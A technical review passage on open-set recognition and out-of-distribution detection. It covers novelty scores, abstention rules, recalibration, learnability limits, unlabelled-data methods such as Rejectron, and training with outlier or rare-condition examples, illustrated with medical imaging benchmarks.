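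To study the effect of similarity, Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts new categories into easy and hard groups. For birds, they compared species on 312 visual attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, and called a new species hard if it shared many of them with a known one. For ImageNet, they measured similarity by distance in its tree of concepts. The maximum logit's AUROC fell from 0.88 on easy birds to 0.79 on hard ones, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on ImageNet. Increasing the number of new ImageNet categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by about 0.006. A diagnostic system may therefore be worse at detecting one new disease that resembles pneumonia than at detecting a hundred that resemble none of its known categories.

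Newer comparisons weaken the case for relying on accuracy alone. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared training techniques that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely. Two of them produced networks with about 66% accuracy whose AUROCs differed by 0.1. Accuracy also provides little information once it is close to perfect. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), two models identified known cattle from muzzle photographs with 99.5% and 99.9% accuracy. With a threshold that accepted only one unknown animal in a thousand, they correctly identified 93.6% and 96.1% of the known cattle.

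These scores still work poorly when the classifier is weak. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested networks that sort recordings of brain activity into three seizure types, with accuracy between 55% and 74%. For detecting unknown types, energy had an AUROC of 0.64 and the largest share had 0.55. With energy, a threshold that kept 95% of the networks' ordinary accuracy accepted 85% of the unknown seizures. Energy did better than the largest share in this test but worse in the ImageNet comparison. The largest share also did better than the maximum logit on all four of Rabinowitz and colleagues' main test sets, contrary to Vaze and colleagues' recommendation. No score has consistently performed best, so developers need to compare several on their own network, using new categories that resemble the known ones.

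### Combining ambiguity and novelty

The midway growth and the scar may both need a doctor's attention, but for different reasons. A single score cannot reliably identify both. The largest share misses the scar, while a perfect novelty score would treat the growth as familiar because it belongs to a known category. The rule that Narasimhan and colleagues proved best adds a term for each, like that of Franc and colleagues. The classifier should abstain when

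(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × g > c_in.

As before, p is the chance that the answer is right if the category is known, and g is the likelihood ratio, which is higher for inputs more typical of new cases. The weights c_in and c_out are the penalties for abstaining on a known input and for answering a new one. Only ambiguity matters when c_out is zero, as in Chow's rule, and only novelty matters when the two weights add up to one.

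Suppose both weights are 0.1 and g is 0.2 for the growth and the faint carcinoma but 5 for the scar. The left side comes to 0.42 for the growth, 0.03 for the carcinoma and 0.50 for the scar. The classifier labels the carcinoma and abstains on the other two, as it should.

Developers do not know p or g exactly, so Narasimhan and colleagues estimate them with existing scores, using the largest share for p and a novelty score for g. They prove that the added loss is small if both estimates are accurate. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies an ambiguity term by a novelty term, and this product cannot in general reproduce the best rule.

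In experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, results depended heavily on the novelty score, and adding a poor one could be worse than ignoring novelty. They tested ImageNet networks on eight sets of unfamiliar images, weighting each missed novelty three times as heavily as a wrong answer on a known input. One version of their rule scored how far an input's features depart from the main patterns in the training data. It had the best results on five sets but did worse than the largest share alone on the other three. A second version, which scored the overall size of the features, did worse than the largest share on all eight.

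*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a newer score, MPRisk, for systems that match a face, voice or text to a known category or label it "unknown". MPRisk estimates the chance that the decision the system has already made is wrong, so that a person can check the riskiest decisions. It starts from a mixed prior, which divides half of the initial probability equally among the known categories and spreads the other half continuously over all possible unknown identities. The system then updates these probabilities for each input.

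Suppose the updated probabilities are 70% for Alice, 10% for other known people and 20% for someone unknown. If the system answers "Alice", its risk of error is 30%, because there is a 10% chance that the person is someone else it knows and a 20% chance that the person is unknown. If it answers "unknown", the risk is 80%.

A general measure of uncertainty can wrongly rank inputs by their risk of error. Suppose a classifier gives one input a 50% probability of being each of two people, and gives another a 60% probability of being one person and 5% of being each of eight others. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out probabilities are, is lower for the first input, even though the most likely answer has a 50% risk of error for that input and only 40% for the second.

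A blurred photograph of a known person may look unlike everyone on file, so "unknown" gets a probability near 100% and the apparent risk is near zero. MPRisk therefore adds a penalty when the image's features are too vague to point to any particular person, known or unknown.

Erlygin and colleagues measured how well each score ranked wrong decisions ahead of correct ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On a face benchmark, with a system that accepted 10% of unknown people, MPRisk scored 0.83 and the largest share scored 0.75. But the researchers first had to tune separate weights for MPRisk's three types of error and the blur penalty, using cases where they knew which decisions were wrong. With equal weights, MPRisk scored 0.44. A simple statistical model trained on the same cases to predict errors performed about as well as the tuned version. Developers who lack realistic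 examples of unknown inputs cannot count on either method performing this well.

### Why recalibration barely helps

Developers often recalibrate confidence scores so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little to help a classifier choose which inputs to answer. They study the accuracy gap between a real classifier and their ideal system at the same coverage. In the earlier table of ten cases, the classifier got five of its first seven answers right (71%). The ideal system would have got six right (86%), so the gap is 14 percentage points.

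Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five parts:

| Part | Source of the gap | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input does not contain enough information to determine the category | Repeated labelling can measure it; a better model cannot remove it |
| Approximation | The model is too simple to learn the best rule | A larger or more capable network |
| Ranking | Some wrong answers have higher confidence than correct ones | A score that reorders the answers |
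| Sampling | There are too few test cases to measure performance precisely | More cases; four times as many halve this part |
| Training and shift | Training stopped short of the best solution, or the data have changed | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

The sum is an upper limit and its parts interact, so a developer cannot simply divide a measured gap among them. For example, a larger network often reduces both approximation and ranking errors.

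Most recalibration methods change confidence values without changing their order. If a classifier has 93% confidence in its label for a case of a new disease and 55% in a correct label for another case, recalibration might change these to 70% and 40%. A classifier that answers a fixed share of cases would still accept the new-disease case first. Some methods do worse because they round confidence into a few bands, which leaves the choice between cases in the same band to chance.

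Temperature scaling, the most common technique, divides every logit by the same number before softmax, which can occasionally reverse the order of two inputs. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The largest shares are 58% and 51% before scaling, and 41% and 43% after the logits are divided by three. Such reversals are rare because they require a close match between the two patterns of logits. In tests on photographs from 100 categories, temperature scaling made confidence more realistic but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the answers. Rabanser and Papernot did not test inputs from new categories, which they leave to future work.

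Recalibration is still useful when the costs of errors and reviews fix the threshold in advance, as in Chow's rule. It also matters when a rule adds two scores together. In the earlier example, the totals were 0.42 for the growth and 0.50 for the scar. Halving every estimate of g keeps the estimates in the same order but changes the totals to 0.41 and 0.25. If a doctor could review only one of the two photographs, the classifier would now send the growth and call the scar a carcinoma.

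## Why a classifier can be confident about something new

The scores in the previous section all start from what the network computes about an input, so they fail if it computes the same thing for a new disease as for a known one. *COVID-19 detection and heatmap generation in chest x-ray images* describes a model built from 100 X-rays of COVID-19 and 100 of healthy lungs. The model classified most of the 200 unfamiliar X-rays in its test as COVID-19, even with a 90% confidence cut-off. Half of those 200 showed tuberculosis, pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. The other half came from elderly patients with no disease, only slight lung scarring and wear in the spine.

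The training task probably explains much of this. Almost any mark on the lungs distinguishes COVID-19 from healthy lungs, so training did not require the network to learn how COVID-19 differs from pneumonia. If the unfamiliar X-rays came from different machines than the healthy ones, the network's predictions may also have depended partly on the machine. When the developers added 60 of the unfamiliar images to the "non-COVID-19" training category, the model labelled only 7% of the remaining unfamiliar images as COVID-19. But the share of real COVID-19 cases it recognised fell from 97% to 73%, and the added conditions were no longer new to it.

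### Features that the network never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures are built into the usual methods. They reason that training rewards a classifier only for separating its known categories, so the network may ignore a feature that would reveal a new one. They add that a novelty score cannot recover what the network ignored, because if a new category and a known one produce the same features, any score based on those features will be the same for both.

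Li and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on photographs of dogs, the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks.

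A network can separate two or three categories without learning many features, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each one they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to separate known from new images using labelled features of both. Real detectors don't have labelled examples of the new images, yet even the oracle could not cleanly separate the hardest ones from the known images. In a later comparison, the oracle's error (one minus its AUROC) was more than 5% even for the largest network, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data.

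Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a more flexible oracle might detect differences that a linear one misses. Still, the existing scores did worse than the oracle, so the features contained information that the scores didn't capture.

One reason is that a distance score counts every feature, while only a few distinguish any particular new category. In the earlier example, the network had three features, and the scar was detectable because its texture was five standard deviations from normal. With 500 independent features, the squared distance of an ordinary image would average 500 and typically vary by about 32, so the 25 units added by the scar's texture would hardly stand out. When Li and colleagues used the new images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis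 distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best combinations for one set of new images made detection worse on other sets, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what the new category will look like.

### Uncertainty about which category applies

The third premise concerns confidence scores. A low largest share means that no known category stands out, but it is not evidence that none fits. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known categories, which lowers a network's confidence in any single label. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new categories, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

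Being confident about an input that fits no category is the more dangerous error. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet category, as about ordinary images from known categories. One test accepted an image only if the highest probability given to any category passed a threshold. Across 14 networks and three collections of new images, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of new ones on average.

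Li and colleagues found similar results with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted 83–88% of question-and-answer pairs drawn from Wikipedia. It also accepted at least 95% of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI. The SNLI result is weaker evidence because that dataset uses the same three categories as the training data, so it is reasonable for a classifier to answer.

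These experiments show that confidence and distance scores can fail completely on particular new categories. Although the scores measure something other than novelty, they still help when the two usually occur together, and the AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 that Vaze and colleagues obtained suggest they often do. But a developer cannot tell in advance whether the next disease will be an exception.

### Six proposed fixes

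Li and colleagues tested the most common proposals for repairing these scores.

| Fix | Result | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Combine distance with confidence | Better detection of textures for some networks, but no consistent gain on other images | Both scores fail when features overlap |
| Train the network to be unsure about unrelated images | Better detection on most test sets, but not on handwritten digits | Accuracy fell by over 10% on known categories whose appearance had changed |
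| Add an "other" category | With cups and skyscrapers as "other", a network trained on keyboards and porcupines detected bottles and cans | It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to its known categories |
| Measure uncertainty about the network's weights | Detection worsened as training data increased | This uncertainty shrinks even if new categories still exist |
| Use larger networks and more data | Slow improvement | The largest network still had overlapping features |
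| Model how common each input is among known cases | Better models were sometimes worse detectors | The model has no information about new cases |

The fourth fix is often an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement is a warning that an input may be unfamiliar. With few training examples, many different networks fit the data, and they may disagree about an unfamiliar input. With unlimited examples of the known categories, the networks would give the same answers, and could all call a dog a cat if dogs weren't among those categories. A hospital that kept adding scans of known diseases might therefore make its ensemble worse at detecting new ones.

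Modelling the known inputs, the last and seemingly most principled fix, supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio g, and the best abstention rule needs the whole ratio. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for known cases and on 2 for new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Under a perfect model of the known cases, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, yet g is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.002 at −2. Using this model as a novelty score gives an AUROC of 0.86, while treating higher values as more novel gives 0.92. The second score is better only because it uses the fact that new cases have higher values, which nobody could learn from the known cases.

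### What no training method can guarantee

Experiments cannot rule out a better method that nobody has tried. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove limits for every method that trains only on known categories. In their framework, a classifier h labels each input with a known category or as "new". Let R_in(h) be its average loss on known inputs, R_out(h) its average loss on new ones, and α the share of inputs that are new. Its overall risk is

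R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h).

A training method A receives a sample S of n labelled known examples and chooses a classifier A(S) from a class H. Detection is learnable if some method satisfies

E[R_α(A(S))] − inf R_α(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

Here E is the average over possible training samples, and inf is the lowest risk that classifiers in H can approach. The same ε(n) must work for every α and every combination of known and new inputs under consideration.

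In their first theorem, Fang and colleagues place no restriction on what new inputs look like, and they prove that detection is then not learnable if H contains even two different ways of dividing inputs into known and new. The difficulty is that known and new inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain kind of scan makes up 10% of known cases and 50% of new ones, and the classifier always answers correctly when the case is known. If 1% of cases are new, answering these scans causes errors on 0.5% of all cases, while labelling them "new" causes errors on 9.9%. If half of all cases are new, the figures are 25% and 5%, so the classifier should label them "new". The training data look the same in both situations, so no amount of data can show which choice is right.

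The second theorem assumes that known and new inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For every possible input, some classifier in H would label it "new".
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in H can accept as known.
- The known-or-new decisions in H have a finite VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that they can divide in every possible way.

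A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but it is an obstacle to detecting new kinds of input, because a limited class of classifiers cannot draw boundaries tight enough to exclude every possible new input. For basic neural networks with softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap between known and new inputs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 to the power of 150,528 possible versions, which is too many for the guarantee to be of practical help.

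Measuring success by AUROC removes the dependence on α, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility theorems for it, because different new categories can require different rankings. They also prove that detection can succeed when a gap separates new inputs from known ones and the range of possible inputs is limited. They don't establish when it can succeed for new categories that closely resemble known ones, though these are often the new categories that matter most in medicine.

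### Weakening the demand

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, take a more hopeful view, since detectors often do reasonably well in practice. They study only the decision between known and new. Fang and colleagues require that a given number of examples be enough for every situation under consideration, which is called uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a non-uniform version, in which the method may need more examples for some known categories than for others. This makes detection possible under several assumptions:

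| Assumption | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with one number for all situations? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and new inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap larger than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if known inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on size |
| No overlap, and known inputs fill a region with no dents or holes | No, with two or more features | No |
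| As in the previous row, but known inputs do not concentrate on the region's edge | Yes | No |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility result because it holds even for the weaker demand and with no limit on the classifiers. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no method can guarantee an average error rate below α(1 − α) in every such situation. If 10% of inputs are new, that limit is 9%, while a classifier that treats everything as known would have an error rate of 10%, so ruling out overlap guarantees almost no improvement.

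If a gap of at least τ separates new inputs from known ones, a classifier can accept inputs closer than τ to a training example and abstain on the rest. It will then abstain on every new input and, with enough examples, accept nearly all known cases. But the developer must know τ in advance, and nobody can measure the distance to a disease that has not appeared. Garov and Chaudhuri expect such gaps to exist in the features of a suitably trained network. Whether they do depends on what the network learned. In the dogs and cats example, animals that are easy to tell apart in photographs had almost the same features.

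### Learning from unlabelled cases

Hospitals have information that these training methods lack, namely the scans now arriving, even if nobody has labelled them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, combine such inputs with abstention to obtain a guarantee under any change in the inputs, however large. Let P be the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of later ones. The developer has n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. A fixed rule gives every input one of two labels, and this rule belongs to a class C of VC dimension d. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

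1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search C for an alternative that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the later inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no alternative disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the later inputs, counting only those that h would still answer.

Suppose a program is malicious when some measurement lies within an unknown range. In the training data, the malicious programs have values from 4 to 6, and some harmless ones have values of 1 and 9. The true range could begin anywhere between 1 and 4 and end anywhere between 6 and 9. If many later programs fall in those gaps, Rejectron abstains on them. This works because the true rule is one of the alternatives the search considers. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs it still answered, the search could find the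 true rule, so it would continue.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, wrong answers make up at most 2ε of inputs from Q and abstentions at most ε of inputs from P, where

ε = √[8d ln(2n) / n] + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) explains that this kind of guarantee requires both abstention and unlabelled inputs. Without abstention, the classifier would have to guess on inputs unlike its training examples. Without the unlabelled inputs, an attacker could find a single mistake and send the same input thousands of times. Each copy might look ordinary on its own, but the sudden cluster would stand out when the unlabelled inputs are examined together.

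The guarantee limits abstentions to ε on inputs drawn from the training distribution, P. On later inputs, drawn from Q, the limit is ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 30% of later scans are unlike anything in training and the rest are unchanged, the classifier may abstain on slightly more than 30%. If all of them are unlike anything in training, it may abstain on every scan. The error limit counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so selective risk, the error rate among the inputs the classifier answers, can be much higher. If coverage were only 10%, wrong answers on 5% of all inputs would mean a selective risk of 50%.

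The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With a very simple class of VC dimension 10, a million labelled examples, a million unlabelled inputs and δ at 5%, ε is about 3.4%, so the guarantee allows wrong answers on 6.8% of inputs. A classifier could miss every case of a new disease that accounted for 1% of scans and still meet the guarantee. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can greatly improve on this rate in general.

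### Why new categories are a harder case

The guarantee assumes that every later input has a correct label and that the rule for assigning it has not changed. It can cover a classifier that labels lung scans "normal" or "abnormal", because a scan with signs of COVID-19 is still abnormal, but it does not directly cover one that must name the disease when its categories don't include COVID-19. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the rule changes, such as when a new law alters which images are illegal.

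One way around this is to use "known" and "new" as the labels, with only known examples in the training set. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this all-negative training set as a form of anomaly detection. The guarantee then applies if a rule in C separates known from new perfectly, so the two again cannot overlap. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the method now also uses unlabelled examples of the new category. But it may also abstain on scans of known diseases from a new machine, since those differ from the training data too.

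Kalai and Kanade offer a version that developers could build from ordinary classifiers. Among inputs that receive the same predicted label, a second classifier learns to pick out later inputs that clearly differ from training inputs, with a heavy penalty for picking out training inputs. The system abstains on the inputs that the second classifier picks out.

The experiments so far provide limited support. In *Beyond Perturbations* (NeurIPS 2020), Goldwasser and colleagues trained a system on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and it abstained mostly on the capitals. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that this test used a much simplified version of the algorithm, and doubted that developers would often have later inputs but leave them unlabelled. The second objection seems weaker for hospitals, where scans accumulate faster than experts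 can label them.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended the approach to sequences of actions and found evidence that the unlabelled data matter. They weakened the motors of a simulated walking robot and let its controller hand over to an expert when other trained controllers disagreed with it. This closed 51% of the performance gap with the expert when the other controllers had learned from unlabelled recordings of the changed robot, but only 16% when they were near-copies of the robot's own controller. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such recordings may not exist before deployment and that a large change could make the system stop in nearly every episode.

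### What developers can expect

Before deployment, developers can run the oracle test by leaving one disease out of the network's training, then checking whether a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of that disease can detect it from the network's features. If it cannot, other novelty scores are unlikely to help, and the network probably needs training on a wider range of conditions. If it can but the novelty score misses the disease, another score might work. A good result is evidence about new diseases similar to the one left out, but it does not guarantee the same result for others.

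Unlabelled cases collected after deployment allow a stronger kind of detection, but only once a new disease is common enough to form a visible cluster. This may help later patients, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that recognising a new disease can be valuable even in hindsight. Detecting the first case still depends on the disease looking unusual to a network that was never trained to detect it. Abstentions may rise because of a new disease or just a new scanner, and someone has to examine the cases to find out which.

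## Training a classifier with examples of the unknown

The novelty scores described so far use the features an ordinary classifier has learned. Developers can instead change the training so that the network learns when to abstain. These methods differ mainly in the data they need. Some use only data from the known categories, while others use labelled cases of rare diseases that developers have kept out of the taxonomy.

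### A reject output that needs no unknown examples

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, gave a network an extra output, g(x), which runs from 0 to 1 and controls whether the system answers. The developer picks a target coverage c, and training minimises

average(ℓ × g) / average(g) + λ × max(0, c − average(g))²

Here ℓ is the classification loss on one training input, and the average of g is the coverage. The first term is the average loss on the inputs the network answers. The second term penalizes the network for answering a smaller share of inputs than the target, with λ set to 32.

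Suppose four training images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the target is to answer 75% of them. If the network answers all four, its average loss is 0.65, with no penalty. If it abstains on the last image, the average falls to 0.2, again with no penalty. If it abstains on the last two, the average falls to 0.15, but missing the target adds a penalty of 32 × 0.25², or 2. The total is therefore lowest when the network abstains on only the last image.

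Training the two parts together also lets the network concentrate on the inputs it will answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare the network to a student who must answer five of ten exam questions and studies only the five easiest topics. A network that did this from the start might never learn useful features, so they added a third output that must classify every training image and is used only during training.

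On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the network got 0.86% of its answers wrong when it answered 80% of the images, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its largest share. Hendrickx and colleagues call this design an integrated rejector and note that it can improve both parts, though it may need a new learning algorithm. But every image in the experiment belonged to a known category. The loss trains the network to abstain on known inputs it is likely to get wrong, so a new disease that resembles an easy case would still get an answer.

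### Background data

Training on unrelated inputs gives the network some experience of things outside the taxonomy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on their known categories together with a large, varied collection of other images or text. For K known categories, the loss is

average of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average of [−(1/K) × Σ log p_k(x′)]

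The first average runs over known inputs x, where p_y(x) is the softmax share of the correct category. The second runs over background inputs x′ and is lowest when every known category gets the same share. The scar in the first softmax example had shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so its term in the second average is 1.41. Equal shares would reduce that term to 1.10, while shares of 98%, 1% and 1% would raise it to 3.08. The network learns to spread its shares more evenly on background inputs, so the system can abstain when the largest share is low.

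This raised the average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.88 for a classifier of 100 kinds of object, and from 0.82 to 0.99 for a classifier of written questions that was also trained on Wikipedia sentences. A network for reading house numbers even got better at detecting emojis after exposure to ordinary photographs. The object results may be somewhat inflated, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed individual background images that also appeared in the CIFAR collections but may have left other pictures of the same kinds of object.

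Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, independently proposed nearly the same loss, which they call entropic open-set loss. Their objectosphere loss adds a term for the length of the feature list, ‖F(x)‖:

- for a known input, λ × max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)²
- for a background input, λ × ‖F(x)‖²

The added term pushes the network to produce feature vectors of length ξ or more for known inputs and near zero for background inputs. Ordinary networks already have a weaker form of this tendency, which Vaze and colleagues later used to explain the success of the maximum logit.

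Dhamija and colleagues compared these losses with the older approach of adding an "unknown" category. They trained one set of networks on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as background, and tested them on Devanagari characters. They trained another set on the ten CIFAR-10 categories, with half of the CIFAR-100 category groups as background and the other half for testing. The table gives the share of known inputs that each network classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the unfamiliar ones.

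| Training | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Known categories only | 8% | 23% |
| Added "unknown" category | 75% | 34% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 96% | 35% |
| Objectosphere loss | 97% | 36% |

Dhamija and colleagues argue that adding a category for unknown inputs forces them all into one region of feature space, however little they have in common. The results on digits fit that explanation, but on objects, where the unfamiliar categories varied more, the choice of loss made little difference.

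Background data can also mix known and new inputs. WOODS (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) uses the unlabelled inputs that reach a deployed classifier. It minimises how many of these the system accepts as known, while limiting both false alarms and classification errors on labelled known inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared WOODS with other methods on photographs of apple leaves that were healthy or had one of four diseases, using 1,600 unrelated photographs as background data. When the largest share of probability given to any category was used to separate the leaves from pictures of flowers, the AUROC was 0.42 after ordinary training, 0.76 with WOODS and 0.83 with outlier exposure. It was 0.95 with a loss that lowers the energy of known inputs and raises that of background ones, and 0.999 with an added "unknown" category.

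The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the network only had to separate apple leaves from everything else, whereas a new leaf disease would appear on an apple leaf.

### Synthetic unknowns

Developers who lack suitable background data can generate it, but crude synthetic data fails. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of unfamiliar input.

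PROSER, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, mixes the intermediate features of two inputs from different known categories:

mixture = β × f₁ + (1 − β) × f₂, with β drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The network gets an extra "unknown" output, u, and its loss has three parts with weights a and b:

−log p_y(x) − a × log p_u(x, ignoring y) − b × log p_u(mixture)

The first part favours the correct category. The second favours ranking "unknown" next, above every wrong known category, and the third favours labelling mixtures "unknown".

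Mixtures cover only the space between known categories. In the earlier example with three features, carcinomas centred on (8, 0, 0) and moles on (0, 8, 0). Mixing the two centres always gives a fibrous texture of zero, so training on these mixtures would not teach the network to label the scar at (8, 0, 5) as unknown. It might teach the network to apply that label to the growth midway between the categories, although that growth is merely ambiguous.

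VOS, which *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes, instead estimates how each category's features vary and draws artificial unknowns from the edges, where examples are rare. It could produce a point with a strong fibrous texture. But hundreds of features create far more directions to cover, and *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls finding diverse and representative samples a key remaining challenge.

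The evidence for mixtures is weak on large problems. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* added a re-implementation of PROSER to ordinary networks in three ImageNet tests. Compared with using the largest share alone, PROSER left the AUROC for categories absent from training at 0.88 in one test, raised it from 0.77 to 0.80 in another and lowered it from 0.80 to 0.79 in the third.

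### Rare skin conditions kept out of the taxonomy

A clinic's own records contain real unknowns, in the form of conditions too rare to teach as separate categories. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. Twenty-six conditions had at least 100 cases and became the known categories. The other 199, some with a single case, made up about a fifth of the data. Roy and colleagues split these rare conditions into three groups with no condition in common:

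| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 26 (8,854 cases) | 26 (1,251 cases) | 26 (1,192 cases) |
| Rare conditions | 68 (1,111 cases) | 66 (1,082 cases) | 65 (937 cases) |

They also kept each patient in one group and balanced the groups by skin type and by how dangerous the conditions are if untreated.

If the same rare condition appeared in training and testing, the network could score well by recognising it, and the result would be little evidence of how it handles conditions it had never seen. Validation also needs its own rare conditions, because developers use it to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, instead divided the samples of each unknown category between validation and testing, then chose their detection threshold and other settings on the validation samples. Their classifier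 therefore never trained on the test categories, but those categories had already influenced the system's settings. Roy and colleagues point out that their own test may be too strict, since a deployed classifier would also encounter some of the rare conditions it had trained on.

A single "unknown" category would have to cover 68 conditions with little in common. Roy and colleagues gave each its own output, for 94 in all, and trained the network with the loss

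−log p_y(x) − λ × log p_group(x)

where p_y is the probability of the exact condition and p_group is the total probability of its group, common or rare. Suppose a photograph of a rare condition gets 30% for that condition, 50% for other rare ones and 20% for common ones. The first term is 1.20 and the second, before weighting, is 0.22. The network gains most by naming the condition, but it also gets credit for choosing the right group. At test time, the novelty score is the total probability of the 68 rare outputs. An unfamiliar condition may match none of them closely and still get a high total.

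| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Common conditions only, largest share | 0.72 | 69% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.73 | 68% |
| One "unknown" category | 0.76 | 73% |
| One output per rare condition, λ = 0 | 0.78 | 76% |
| The same, λ = 0.1 | 0.79 | 74% |
| The same, λ = 1 | 0.71 | 51% |

Most of the gain over a single "unknown" category came from the separate outputs. With too much weight on the group term, the network did little more than separate common conditions from rare ones, and it did that poorly. These networks all had the same pre-training on everyday photographs. With three other kinds of pre-training, the new loss (λ = 0.1) again detected rare conditions better than a single "unknown" category did, but accuracy on common conditions fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. A combination of five networks, chosen on the validation conditions, did best, with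 an AUROC of 0.83 and 76% accuracy.

Roy and colleagues also varied the number of rare conditions in training. The AUROC was 0.731 with 17 conditions, 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with 68. They see no plateau and expect more conditions to help. But each gain was smaller than the one before, and the last was smaller than the variation between training runs. The number of cases rose with the number of conditions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

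The combined system's AUROC was 0.89 for the 64 test cases of high-risk conditions. It was 0.94 for the darkest skin types, but that figure is based on only 18 rare cases and 28 common ones.

To estimate the consequences for patients and users, Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to any wrong answer, including labeling a rare condition as a common one. Abstaining carried a penalty of 0.5 if the condition was common and none if it was rare. The combined system had a lower penalty than a simpler one at every level of detection, and its penalty was lowest when it caught 92% of the rare cases.

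That estimate favours abstaining, mainly because rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases. With these penalties and 76% accuracy, the average penalty would be about 0.57 for answering every test case and 0.28 for abstaining on every one. If rare conditions made up a fifth of cases, as in the full data, the figures would be 0.39 and 0.40, so a clinic would probably do better with a threshold that lets the classifier answer more often. The scoring also treats missing a life-threatening disease the same as confusing two harmless rashes, and adds no penalty for reviewing rare cases.

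### How far the training carries over

A classifier trained with an "unknown" category learns to recognize the unknowns it was shown. Li and colleagues showed this on a small scale with cups and skyscrapers, and the ImageNet comparison measured it on a larger one. In the hardest ImageNet test, the known categories, the training unknowns and the unseen categories all came from the same broad groups of objects. The AUROCs below are based on the largest share given to any known category. All the test photographs were new to the networks.

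| Training | Unknown categories shown in training | Unknown categories never shown |
|---|---|---|
| Known categories only | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Added "unknown" category | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 0.91 | 0.83 |

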